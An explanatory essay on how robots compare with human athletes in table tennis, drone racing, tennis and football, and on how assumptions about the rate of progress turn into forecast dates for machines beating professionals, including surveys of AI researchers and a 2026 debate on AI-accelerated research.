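Table tennis is the best test so far. The ball can travel at over 20 metres per second and spin more than 160 times a second, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. The same paper dates the first robot table tennis competition to 1983. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first robot to play full competitive games against people it had never played before. The robot, built by Google DeepMind, is a six-jointed arm on rails that carry it 4 m from side to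 side and 2 m towards and away from the table. It won 13 of 29 matches. It beat every beginner and won 55% of its matches against intermediate players, but lost to all of the most advanced players.

The robot had 17 skills, such as hitting a fast forehand, and another program chose among them each time the opponent hit the ball. A chess program can pick the best move because the piece always lands on the intended square. A robot may do better with a weaker shot that it can make reliably, so this one kept a record of how often each skill had returned similar balls.

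Sony AI's robot, Ace, plays much better. Its arm has six rotating joints and two sliding ones. Nine cameras locate the ball, and three sensors that register only changes in brightness measure its spin. Ace detects the ball's position after a delay of 10.2 milliseconds, during which a ball moving at 20 metres per second travels about 20 cm. In the 220 milliseconds a human takes to react, the same ball would travel 4.4 m, well over the length of the table. This comparison overstates Ace's advantage, because its figure excludes the time it takes to move after detecting the ball. Even so, a human player clearly has to start reading a fast shot before the ball leaves the opponent's bat.

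In the April 2025 matches that Sony AI reported in *Nature*, Ace won three of five against elite players, who had over ten years' experience and trained for 20 hours a week on average, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). It lost both matches against professionals but won one game. When the paper came out, Sony AI (2026) also reported that Ace had beaten one professional and lost to another in December 2025.

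From February to April 2026, Ace played eight more professionals. The table, based on Sony AI's published figures, shows the share of best-of-three matches it won in each session. Women and men have separate world rankings.

| Opponent | Date | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 17 February | 195 | 100% | No |
| Shiomi (woman) | 26 February | 32 | 75% | No |
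| Shiomi (woman) | 18 March | 32 | 100% | No |
| Kihara (woman) | 25 March | 13 | 100% | Yes |
| Hirano (woman) | 21 April | 5 | 100% | Yes |
| Ono (man) | 4 March | 296 | 0% | No |
| Okano (man) | 18 March | 179 | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 25 March | 99 | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi (man) | 25 March | 211 | 50% | Yes |

Ace won at least three quarters of its matches in every session against a woman, but half or fewer in three of the four sessions against men. After losing to Ace, Miu Hirano guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Her guess about men looks too high, since the three men who held Ace to half its matches or fewer had never ranked above 99th. But world rankings may underrate players who compete mainly in a national league.

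All eight players were facing Ace for the first time, so, like AlphaStar's early opponents, they had little chance to find its weaknesses. Hirano said she could not read its state of mind as she would a person's, though this might get easier with practice. Shiomi played Ace twice and did worse the second time, but she is only one player, and the robot may have improved in between.

The rules are also a little unclear. Sony AI says the 2025 matches followed the international federation's regulations, while Nature Asia refers to the Japanese professional league's. The 2026 matches can't have followed the international rules exactly, because four games ended 11–10 and those rules require a two-point lead.

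Even so, Ace plays at a professional standard, so machines can handle fast perception and movement. Ace beat professionals 43 years after the first robot table tennis competition, while Go took 49 years from the first program to the defeat of the top-ranked player. The comparison is rough, since Ace has not beaten the best men and the effort put into the two games varied enormously, but it doesn't support the idea that physical skill always takes machines longer.

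### Practising in simulation

A program that learns Go practises on an exact copy of the board and can play millions of games without wearing anything out. Robots practise much more slowly. D'Ambrosio and colleagues ruled out training their robot with human partners because an earlier project had needed six hours of real play to tune a robot to rally with one person.

Most robot athletes therefore learn in simulation. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually adjusts its behavior to increase that reward. Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift this way to race a four-propeller drone through a course of seven gates.

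1. They wrote a simulation of the drone that included lift, air resistance, the motors and the battery's voltage.
2. They defined a reward for each moment t. Its main term is proportional to d(t−1) − d(t), where d is the distance to the next gate, so the drone earns more by approaching the gate faster. Smaller terms reward it for flying smoothly and keeping the gate in view, and a crash costs it points.
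3. A hundred simulated drones practised at once for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
4. The researchers flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while external cameras measured its true position, and compared the flight with the simulation.
5. They added the errors they had found to the simulation and trained the program for another 20 million steps.
6. They loaded the finished program onto the drone, which then raced using only its own camera and motion sensors.

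The real flights were necessary because machines and their surroundings don't behave exactly as a simulation's equations predict, and real sensors are less accurate than simulated ones.

Small errors in the physics matter at high speed. In the tennis simulation of Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, air resistance slows a ball moving at speed v at a rate of kv². Ignoring gravity, a ball that starts at speed v₀ has slowed after x metres to

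v = v₀ e^(−kx).

Suppose a robot has practised only with k = 0.01 but the true value is 0.04, the two ends of the range the researchers used. The robot predicts that a ball hit at 15 metres per second will cover 10 metres in 0.70 seconds. The real ball covers only about 8.8 metres in that time, so the robot swings while the ball is still more than a metre away.

Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the course and flew drones of the same weight, shape and power. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. A pilot equal in skill to the champions would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so these results alone don't show that Swift was better. Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than any by a human, which is stronger evidence.

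Swift's races were an unusually fair comparison between human and machine because both flew the same kind of drone. But Swift had learned only one course, and a change in lighting could have disrupted its vision system. It had not learned to continue after a crash, and it did not take its opponent into account. Four of its ten defeats came from collisions with the other drone.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with the gap between simulation and reality differently. They recorded five hours of strokes and footwork by five amateur tennis players in a 3 m by 5 m area. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid first learned to imitate these movements. A second program then learned to return balls by combining the movements and correcting the angle of the wrist. During training, the researchers randomly varied the ball's weight, bounce and air resistance, and added errors to the robot's measurements of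 the ball, so the robot had to learn strokes that worked under many conditions.

In real rallies with people, the robot landed 91% of its forehands and 78% of its backhands in the opponent's half. A version trained without variation in the ball's physics landed 17% and 25%. These percentages are consistent with small samples, about 20 balls for the full system and 14 for the other, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The full system was still less accurate on real hardware, where its forehands landed 3.2 m from the target on average, compared with 1.3 m in simulation.

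Training with random variation alone doesn't always work. In simulated tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, a drone trained this way could not finish a lap once they added realistic errors. Racing drones fly close to their physical limits, which may leave less room for a flying style that has to suit many conditions.

The human data that these methods need is also getting easier to collect. *ATHLETE* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tennis strokes from a ten-minute video of one player's practice session and footwork from a public collection of human movements. The humanoid hit 90% of balls on its forehand side and 87% on its backhand side, although hitting a ball is easier than landing it in court.

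Robots still need some experience of real opponents. A program can learn Go by playing against itself because the rules are all it needs, but a table tennis robot needs data on the shots people hit. DeepMind started with 40 minutes of human-versus-human play and 480 balls from a machine. It then alternated for three months between simulation and real games against more than 50 opponents, and the robot was still improving at the end. Sony AI likewise added shots from professionals to Ace's training before Ace could beat them consistently.

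Football robots could start by learning from recordings of people playing one another, as DeepMind's robot did. But professionals may play differently against robots, and nobody can record that until professionals and robots play each other.

### Bodies and software

Engineers can copy a better program to every robot in minutes, but they have to design, build and test a better leg. Several robots have run into hardware limits. DeepMind's robot could not learn a special skill for the fastest balls, partly because of its hardware. Ace matched the professionals' ball speed in 2026 but not their most extreme spin. Zhang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* that humanoid table tennis robots struggle with balls that land just over the net, because a robot that stretches too far may hit the table or fall.

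However, a robot can improve a lot through software while its body stays nearly the same. Sony AI credits retraining for most of Ace's progress between its losses to professionals in 2025 and its wins in 2026. The team enlarged the neural networks, improved the simulated physics and found a better way to search for difficult serves. It also removed more than 4 kg from the robot and fitted stronger motors to two of its joints, but it doesn't say how much each change contributed.

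Humanoid bodies have also improved faster than the argument assumes. The winning time over 100 m more than halved in a year, and researchers can now buy a capable body instead of building one. For the table tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the company AgiBot gave every team the same robot, 1.73 m tall and 55 kg. The winning team had developed its software on a rail-mounted arm and adapted it to a humanoid in about ten days, according to The Beijing News' *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026). If software can be adapted to a new body that quickly, a better body could improve a team's results almost at once.

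Humanoids are still far behind Ace at table tennis. At the opening ceremony, one kept up a 20-exchange rally with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. The leader of the University of Hong Kong team told The Beijing News that Ding was hitting balls to keep the rally going, although they were wide enough to make the robot take large sideways steps. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the robots relied entirely on ten cameras around the table to see the game. The Hong Kong team had designed its system for cameras on the robot, but according to Zhang, it also connected the robot to the external cameras for the competition.

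A tennis match on the same day attracted more attention. A humanoid from the Beijing company Galbot faced Zheng Jie, a former Wimbledon semi-finalist. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) reports that the robot returned forehands and backhands, fell on its back while chasing a high ball, and got up within seconds. It gives no score, and eWEEK's *Galbot Tennis Robot Takes on Humans at Beijing Robot Games* (2026) describes the event as a demonstration.

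Galbot announced more than 100 consecutive autonomous rallies in *World's First Autonomous Humanoid Tennis Match* (2026). The Next Web's *Galbot Robots complete 100 consecutive rallies against a tennis champion* notes that nobody outside Galbot has verified the rally count or the claim that no one was steering the robot. The champion, Zheng, had retired ten years earlier and ranked 15th in the world at her peak.

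The event is decent evidence that a humanoid can move around a court and keep a rally going with a strong, cooperative player, but not that it could win a set. Galbot had developed its tennis technology with Tsinghua University, and the version Zhang and colleagues tested needed motion-capture cameras around the court and reflective tape on the ball. The researchers acknowledge that returning balls to a target is still different from playing a real match.

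### Football

Football is the hardest case because players collide and must cooperate and keep going for ninety minutes. When B-Human beat HTWK Robots at eleven-a-side in July 2026, the match lasted only one half, and B-Human's robot, the Booster K1, was a little under a metre tall. The pitch, however, was much larger than the robots were used to, according to DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions*.

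The following month, two humanoid football competitions in Beijing used pitches of 22 by 14 m, much larger than those at earlier RoboCup tournaments, according to DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026). A standard international pitch, at 105 by 68 m, has about 23 times the area.

#### Standard bodies and new leagues

RoboCup reorganised its football leagues for 2026 to concentrate on humanoids. It merged the Standard Platform League, in which every team used the same small robot, with the Humanoid League, where many teams had built their own. The new Humanoid Soccer League has Small, Middle and Large divisions, set by robot size and weight. Being able to buy robots has made it easier for teams to take part. UT Austin reports that the number of teams in its division rose from 4 to 22 in a year.

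All 16 teams in the Middle Division used the same robot model, but B-Human won its eight games by an average score of 9.2 to 0.4. According to DFKI, B-Human had developed its own software for running, shooting and standing up, while many rivals relied on the manufacturer's. The results in Beijing were even more lopsided, with a 24–0 win in one semi-final. These margins suggest that most teams could improve a lot without better robots.

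The robots aren't quite interchangeable, though. UT Austin had to borrow a third robot for its matches and spent much of the first two days adapting its software to different cameras and firmware. Its robots also had trouble working out where they were on the larger pitch. Software that depends on a familiar robot and pitch is still far from ready for a World Cup stadium.

Alessandra Rossi told Robohub in January 2026 that RoboCup wanted to keep several types of robot in the league, because the best one today may be out of date in a year or two. She said the 2050 goal had not changed but the path towards it would need adjusting. After the match in July, RoboCup described itself as "more than halfway on the path to the 2050 goal". This is true of the time elapsed, since the midpoint between 1997 and 2050 fell in 2023, but it would be hard to defend as a measure of how well the robots play.

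#### Teamwork, energy and safety

Teamwork is probably the least serious of football's extra problems. Kaufmann and colleagues list Dota 2, a video game for teams of five, among the games in which trained programs have outperformed humans. The Dota 2 programs received the positions of visible players directly from the game, whereas a robot footballer has to find its teammates by looking. But the best robots are starting to manage this, and DFKI attributes B-Human's win in the eleven-a-side match to its passing.

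The severity of the energy problem is harder to judge. The longest matches in Beijing had two halves of 15 minutes. If teams could change batteries at half-time, a robot in a full-length match would have to run as hard as a professional for 45 minutes, three times as long as a half in Beijing. A humanoid has run a half-marathon in about 50 minutes, but steady running doesn't put the same demands on motors and batteries as repeated sprints, turns and falls.

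Safety is the most serious problem because it affects both the match and the preparation for it. The Next Web reports that robots with very hard kicks have hurt bystanders at other events. Cheng Hao, the head of Booster Robotics, said in Taipei Times (2025) that robots must be "completely safe" before they play football with people. He suggested a match with real attacking and defending in which winning doesn't matter, so that spectators can learn to trust the robots.

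In football, safety may conflict with winning, because a robot that holds back in every tackle would be easier to beat. Table tennis avoids this problem because a table separates the players. The risk of injury also limits practice. Ace improved partly by playing stronger and stronger people, but footballers are unlikely to practise with a robot that could break their legs. Better sensors and softer bodies might solve this, but no robot has yet beaten good human players at a contact sport.

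### What each sport demands

Sports scientists distinguish between closed skills, in which the surroundings are stable and the athlete decides when to act, and open skills, in which the athlete has to respond to other people or a changing situation. Sprinting relies mostly on closed skills and football mostly on open ones, but many sports combine the two. A member of one team at the Beijing table tennis event told Zhang that serving depended more on planned movements, while returning the ball required the robot to perceive and decide in real time.

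| Sport | Main skill | Contact or team play | Machine's body | Source of its view | Best result against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m and half-marathon | Closed | Neither | Humanoid | Not clear for every race | Faster than the human records |
| Drone racing | Mostly closed | Accidental collisions | Same as the human pilots' drones | On board | Won 15 of 25 races against champions |
| Table tennis (Ace) | Open | Neither | Specialised arm | Sensors around the table | Beat seven of eight professionals in 2026 |
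| Table tennis (humanoids) | Open | Neither | Humanoid | Cameras around the table | Friendly rallies |
| Tennis | Open | Neither | Humanoid | Cameras around the court in research tests | Rallies, but no match result |
| Football | Open | Both | Humanoid | On board | Lost to a RoboCup human team in 2025 |

The difference between physical and strategic games is therefore too broad to explain the dates by itself. Machines have succeeded with an open skill, with a humanoid body and with on-board vision, but in different sports. Ace has no legs and relies on sensors around the table. The fastest humanoids don't have to respond to an opponent's shots, and Swift used on-board vision only on a course known in advance. No machine has yet combined all three at a professional standard, and football requires all three, plus contact and teamwork.

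A humanoid that beat a professional at table tennis using only its own cameras would be much more informative for forecasting the 2050 goal than another sprint record.

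## How assumptions about the pace of progress become dates

Two roboticists can watch the same match, agree on how badly the robots played, and still predict dates decades apart for the first robot victory over professionals. Each has to make assumptions about how far the robots are behind the best humans, how much they improve each year, whether that rate will increase, how much effort people will put into the game, and what counts as a win. Most surveys collect only the date, so readers have to guess which assumptions produced it.

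### A worked example

Take an invented sport in which robots and people share an Elo scale. In 2026 the best robot is 2,000 points behind the human champion, whose rating stays the same. If robots gain r points in the first year, and the yearly gain then grows by a fraction g every year, their total gain after n years is

r[(1 + g)ⁿ − 1] / g.

They catch up when this equals the gap D, which happens after

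n = ln(1 + gD/r) / ln(1 + g)

years. If the yearly gain never changes, the wait is simply D / r, the straight-line method that worked fairly well for chess.

At a steady gain of 50 points a year, robots catch the champion in 40 years, or in 2066. At 100 points a year, they take 20 years, or until 2046. If the gain starts at 50 points a year and grows by 10% annually, they take ln 5 / ln 1.1, or about 17 years, and catch up in 2043. The table starts from the 2066 forecast and changes one assumption at a time.

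| Assumption changed | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2066 |
| The gap is 1,500 points | 30 | 2056 |
| The gap is 2,500 points | 50 | 2076 |
| Robots gain 100 points a year | 20 | 2046 |
| Robots gain 25 points a year | 80 | 2106 |
| The gain grows by 5% a year | 23 | 2049 |
| The gain grows by 10% a year | 17 | 2043 |
| The gain shrinks by 2% a year | 80 | 2106 |
| The gain shrinks by 3% a year | Never | – |
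| Nobody works on the sport until 2036 | 50 | 2076 |
| Robots need only match a professional 500 points below the champion | 30 | 2056 |
| Robots must score 90% against the champion | 48 | 2074 |

The size of the gap is the easiest of these assumptions to check, because anyone can watch the robots play. An error of 500 points in the gap moves the date by only ten years. The date depends most on how fast the yearly gain grows or shrinks. Going from 10% growth to 2% shrinkage moves the date from 2043 to 2106. At 3% shrinkage, total gains can never exceed 50 / 0.03, or about 1,667 points, which is less than the gap, so the robots never catch up.

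A forecast that assumes growth also depends less on how bad the robots are now. If the gap were 4,000 points instead of 2,000, the steady forecast would move forty years later, to 2106, while the forecast with 10% growth would move only six years, to 2049. This may be why a video of robots falling over can convince one viewer that robots are a century away from beating humans at football without changing another viewer's forecast.

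A few years of results wouldn't show who was right. After three years, robots would have gained 150 points at a steady pace, or about 165 if the yearly gain grew by 10% a year. A 15-point lead gives an expected score of about 52%, and it would take roughly 1,900 games to distinguish that from 50%. Forecasters of robot football have no rating to work from.

A single forecaster may also be unsure about growth. Suppose she gives equal chances to 10% growth, 5% growth, no change, 2% shrinkage and 3% shrinkage. Her median date is 2066, but the possible dates run from 2043 to 2106, and she gives a 20% chance that robots never win. Her dates extend further after the median than before it, even though she thinks growth and shrinkage are equally likely.

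### What researchers think drives progress

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about five possible sources of AI progress: researchers' effort, the falling cost of computing, work on larger training datasets, funding, and better algorithms. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have advanced if the previous decade had brought only half as much of one of these.

Respondents in the preprint by Grace and colleagues thought that AI progress would have slowed the most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and the least if researchers' effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. But they thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, and they disagreed widely about each.

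The comparison also favours computing because the question uses "half" differently for computing and funding. For computing, respondents had to imagine that costs fell half as far on a logarithmic scale. If costs had really fallen a hundredfold, for example, they had to imagine a tenfold fall, which would leave computing ten times as expensive as it became. For funding, they only had to imagine half as much money. Many respondents also answered 0% or 100%, which made the researchers suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

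These answers are therefore weak support for a forecast that depends on computing alone. They also concern AI in general, whereas a robot footballer needs a better body as well as better software, and cheaper processors don't directly produce stronger joints.

Most researchers think progress in their own fields has sped up. In 2023, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area than in the first, and 17% said it had been slower. In 2016 the figures were 67% and 10%. The median respondent had spent only five or six years in the area, so these answers describe a short period.

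Grace and colleagues also used the straight-line method on these fields. They asked respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. At that rate, an area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty to cover the rest. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years when researchers forecast human-level AI directly and 93 years for the automation of every job.

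Most respondents had seen progress accelerate, so assuming a constant pace should give a date that is too late. Yet their direct forecasts were even later. These answers can be consistent, because human-level AI requires machines to master every task, including those in the slowest fields. But they suggest that many researchers who have seen progress accelerate don't simply assume the acceleration will continue.

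### The 2026 dispute over acceleration

AI can now do some of the work of AI researchers, so better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. People who expect this feedback loop to be strong assume a large and rising g, at least for software.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

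Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI has been much better at settling well-defined problems than at inventing new theories, but thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI lab mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, which it can test by experiment.

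Patel also cites signs that acceleration has begun. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI in its research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

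METR's finding is the strongest of these because it measures progress. The other figures measure how much researchers use AI, and that use could rise sevenfold without making research seven times faster. But METR's finding covers only one company and the kind of task AI does best.

A reader objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work of building general AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that several good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that methods built for one purpose often work for others. For example, researchers designed the transformer, the network behind today's language models, for translation, but it also generates images well.

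Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) whether better software alone can sustain the loop. Labs have limited computing power and real-world data at any time, so for an explosion, AI would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use the same resources, over many rounds, without running out of ideas. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

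Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side, puts the chance above 50%. He thinks AI will probably fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing huge amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly.

Although Erdil's date is 2040, he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. The two men disagree much more about when AI will do everything than about when it will surpass humans at most of the remaining strategic games. Their disagreement could matter a great deal for football.

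Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations, which change more slowly than the technology, will set the pace of its effects on society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents try open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

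That result directly challenges Patel's claim that AI research is easy to check. It doesn't refute the claim, because a lab could make rapid progress by testing thousands of small improvements without an agent ever writing a good paper. Performance in games, however, is easy to check because a match has a score. Kapoor and colleagues' argument about organisations is more relevant to whether anyone will stage the match.

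Forecasters have also estimated the chance of a large acceleration directly. After GPT-5's release in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. The survey used "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with savings from better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

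Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. This shared assumption removed most of the difference between the groups. With eighteen participants, the exact figures mean little, and they predate the evidence that changed Patel's mind.

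### Motors, batteries and physical testing

Even if AI research speeds up tenfold, progress in robot hardware may not. In METR's survey, both groups thought that methods for improving a model after its initial training were the part of AI progress most likely to accelerate, and that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate. Robotics has a similar division between software, which engineers can edit, and hardware, which has to be built.

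How much this delays a robot victory depends on whether better software can make up for worse hardware. In the invented sport, suppose robots gain 30 of their 50 points a year from software and 20 from hardware. If software then improves ten times as fast, they gain 320 points a year and close the 2,000-point gap in just over six years, by 2032. But if 800 of those points can come only from better hardware, gaining them takes 40 years at 20 points a year. The robots then don't win until 2066, even though they have all the software they need by 2030.

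Real robots give some support to both possibilities. Sony AI credits retraining for most of its table tennis robot's recent progress, so the software had plenty of room to improve on nearly the same hardware. But software can't push a motor past its top speed, and a robot footballer that can't keep up with a winger will lose however well it anticipates play.

AI could also help design the hardware. Suppose a new robot leg takes a year: four months to design, five to make and three to test. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the cycle still takes 8.4 months, so legs improve only about 1.4 times as fast. If simulation also replaces two of the three months of testing, the cycle falls to 6.4 months and legs improve nearly twice as fast. To get close to a tenfold speed-up, engineers would have to make and test parts faster as well.

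Some tests are hard to shorten. Testing whether a battery will survive 1,000 charges, at two hours each, takes 83 days. Running many batteries side by side lets an engineer compare more designs, but each test still takes 83 days. This delay matters less for sport than for commerce, because a robot that only has to win one match doesn't need a battery that lasts for years.

Safety is a harder case. Suppose professional footballers will play against robots only if the chance of a serious injury is below one in a thousand per match. To be 95% confident of that from match results alone, the organisers would need about 3,000 matches in a row without a serious injury, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. At ten matches a week, that would take almost six years, and a major change to the robot could mean starting again. Crash-test dummies and simulations could reduce the number of matches needed, if players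 trusted them.

Kapoor and colleagues discuss a similar problem in medicine, where AI may discover drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They argue that this doesn't settle the matter, because people can change how testing works, for example by doing more of it on computers. The same is true of robots, so a forecaster who expects AI to speed up only the design stage should give a much later date for football than one who expects engineers to reorganise the whole process.

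METR's survey suggests that people can agree about software and still disagree in this way. Participants also forecast extreme events in the wider world, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. A gap remained even when participants assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times faster. The superforecasters' reasons included technical and physical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene.

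### Effort and incentives

Progress at a game also depends on funding. Suppose small teams in the invented sport gain 50 points a year, and a wealthy lab could gain 250.

| When the lab joins | Date robots catch the champion |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 2037 |
| 2046 | 2050 |
| Never | 2066 |

All three dates fit the same view of what robots can do now and how quickly a serious project could improve them. DeepMind's entry into computer Go was a real example of such a project.

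A lab that wants publicity has most reason to enter a game when it thinks it can win soon. Labs may therefore join late, and progress will then look sudden to anyone who was following the small teams already working on the game. Other games, such as Angry Birds, may never attract a lab, so a long wait for an AI victory is weak evidence that a game is hard.

Humanoid sport now benefits from work done for other industries. Companies that want to sell robots to factories and warehouses have to improve balance, motors and batteries, and robot football teams can buy the resulting machines. The number of teams at robot competitions has also grown, but it is only a rough guide to effort, since a team can be a few students with a borrowed robot. Total spending on humanoids would overstate the effort, because much of it pays for work that has nothing to do with sport.

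Commercial work won't necessarily produce everything football needs. Warehouse robots have to avoid people, so their makers have no reason to teach them to tackle. Forecasters who expect general spending on humanoids to advance robot football should therefore expect faster progress in running and balance than in physical contact.

### "Feasible" and "will happen"

Dates in the AI Impacts surveys are for when a milestone will be feasible, so they leave out the time it takes for somebody to stage the contest. Most questions on forecasting sites include that time.

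The difference can be large even when everyone agrees about the technology. Suppose a robot good enough to beat the badminton champion becomes feasible in 2046, and in every later year there is a 10% chance that someone builds it and stages the match. The chance that the match has happened then reaches 50% in 2053. If the yearly chance is 50%, it reaches 50% in 2047. A forecaster could therefore answer 2046 when asked when the robot will be feasible and 2053 when asked when the match will have happened, without contradiction.

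Forecasts under the feasibility wording still depend on earlier research effort, because a lab given a year to reach the milestone would start with the knowledge and equipment that already existed. If nobody has spent the previous decade learning how to make a humanoid that can tackle safely, even the richest lab may be unable to do it in twelve months. Someone who expects little work on robot football should therefore give a later date under either wording.

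For the same reason, forecasters can't always add a few years to the date when a feat becomes feasible to get the date when an AI achieves it. An AI might meet a popular challenge with a large prize almost as soon as doing so is feasible, while an obscure challenge might never be met.

### Differences between regions

Groups of researchers can also give different dates without anyone knowing which assumptions they disagree on. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found a gap of 44 years between people educated in Asia and those educated in North America. The two figures don't show that the gap shrank, because the 2023 figure compares Asia with everywhere else combined.

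The 2016 results also include forecasts for particular jobs. The table gives the median number of years until machines could do each of them.

| Event | Educated in North America | Educated in Asia | Asian figure as a share of the North American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.6 | 10.2 | 96% |
| Shop assistant | 20.2 | 10.0 | 50% |
| Surgeon | 41.0 | 31.4 | 77% |
| AI researcher | 123.6 | 109.0 | 88% |
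| Every job | 168.6 | 104.2 | 62% |
| Human-level AI | 74 | 30 | 41% |

The percentages in the last column range from 41% to 96%, but they would be roughly equal if people educated in Asia expected all progress to be faster by the same factor. This group nearly agreed with the North Americans about truck drivers, and Europeans expected machines to replace AI researchers sooner than either group did. Some of this unevenness is probably chance, since only 97 people, from several regions, answered the question about every job.

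In the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* found that people educated in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those educated in North America when the analysis included only personal characteristics. When it also included features of the survey itself, the only significant predictor was whether the question gave years and asked for probabilities or gave probabilities and asked for years.

General optimism about AI is one possible explanation. In an Ipsos survey described in *Asia leads the world in AI optimism* (Kuan, 2026), optimism was strongest in Asia, well ahead of Western Europe and the United States. But people can be hopeful about a technology's effects without expecting it soon, and the survey covered the public, not AI researchers. Attitudes also vary within Asia. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes Japanese attitudes as closer to those in several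 Western countries than to the optimism elsewhere in Asia.

Age and status are less likely explanations, because neither seniority nor citation count predicted respondents' dates in 2016. Where people live and work now might matter more, but the survey data don't show whether it does. Grace and colleagues inferred country of origin from where respondents earned their first degree, and many of those educated in Asia had since moved elsewhere.

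The definition of human-level AI might also have affected the gap, because it requires machines to do every task more cheaply than human workers. Someone who pictured low-paid workers would set a harder standard and should give a later date. If respondents educated in Asia were more likely to do that, the definition would have narrowed the gap rather than caused it.

None of these regional comparisons covers games. The regional groups nearly agreed about truck drivers, so their 11-year gap on human-level AI might not extend to table tennis.

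### Late dates and strict definitions

A late date may reflect a demanding standard for success rather than pessimism about technology. In the invented sport, two forecasters agree on how quickly robots will improve, but the one who requires robots to score 90% against the champion says 2074, while the one who requires them only to match a professional 500 points weaker says 2056.

Definitions can also produce odd results when a broad forecast includes a narrow one. AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave no date for football. But people play football for a living, so a machine that could do every task better than human workers would presumably have to play football better too. On that reading, a researcher's date for football should be no later than their date for every task. The combined forecast for every task was 2047, which would put football just inside RoboCup's 2050 deadline. The equivalent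 forecast for every occupation was 2116. Few respondents can have been thinking about footballers when they answered either question, so neither date is good evidence about RoboCup's goal.

Different assumptions can also produce the same date. One forecaster might think robots are 1,000 points behind humans and gaining 50 a year, and another that they are 2,000 behind and gaining 100. Both would expect robots to catch up in 2046. If robots gained only 50 points the following year, the first forecaster would keep that date, but the second would have 1,950 points left to close and, at the new rate, would move the date to 2066.
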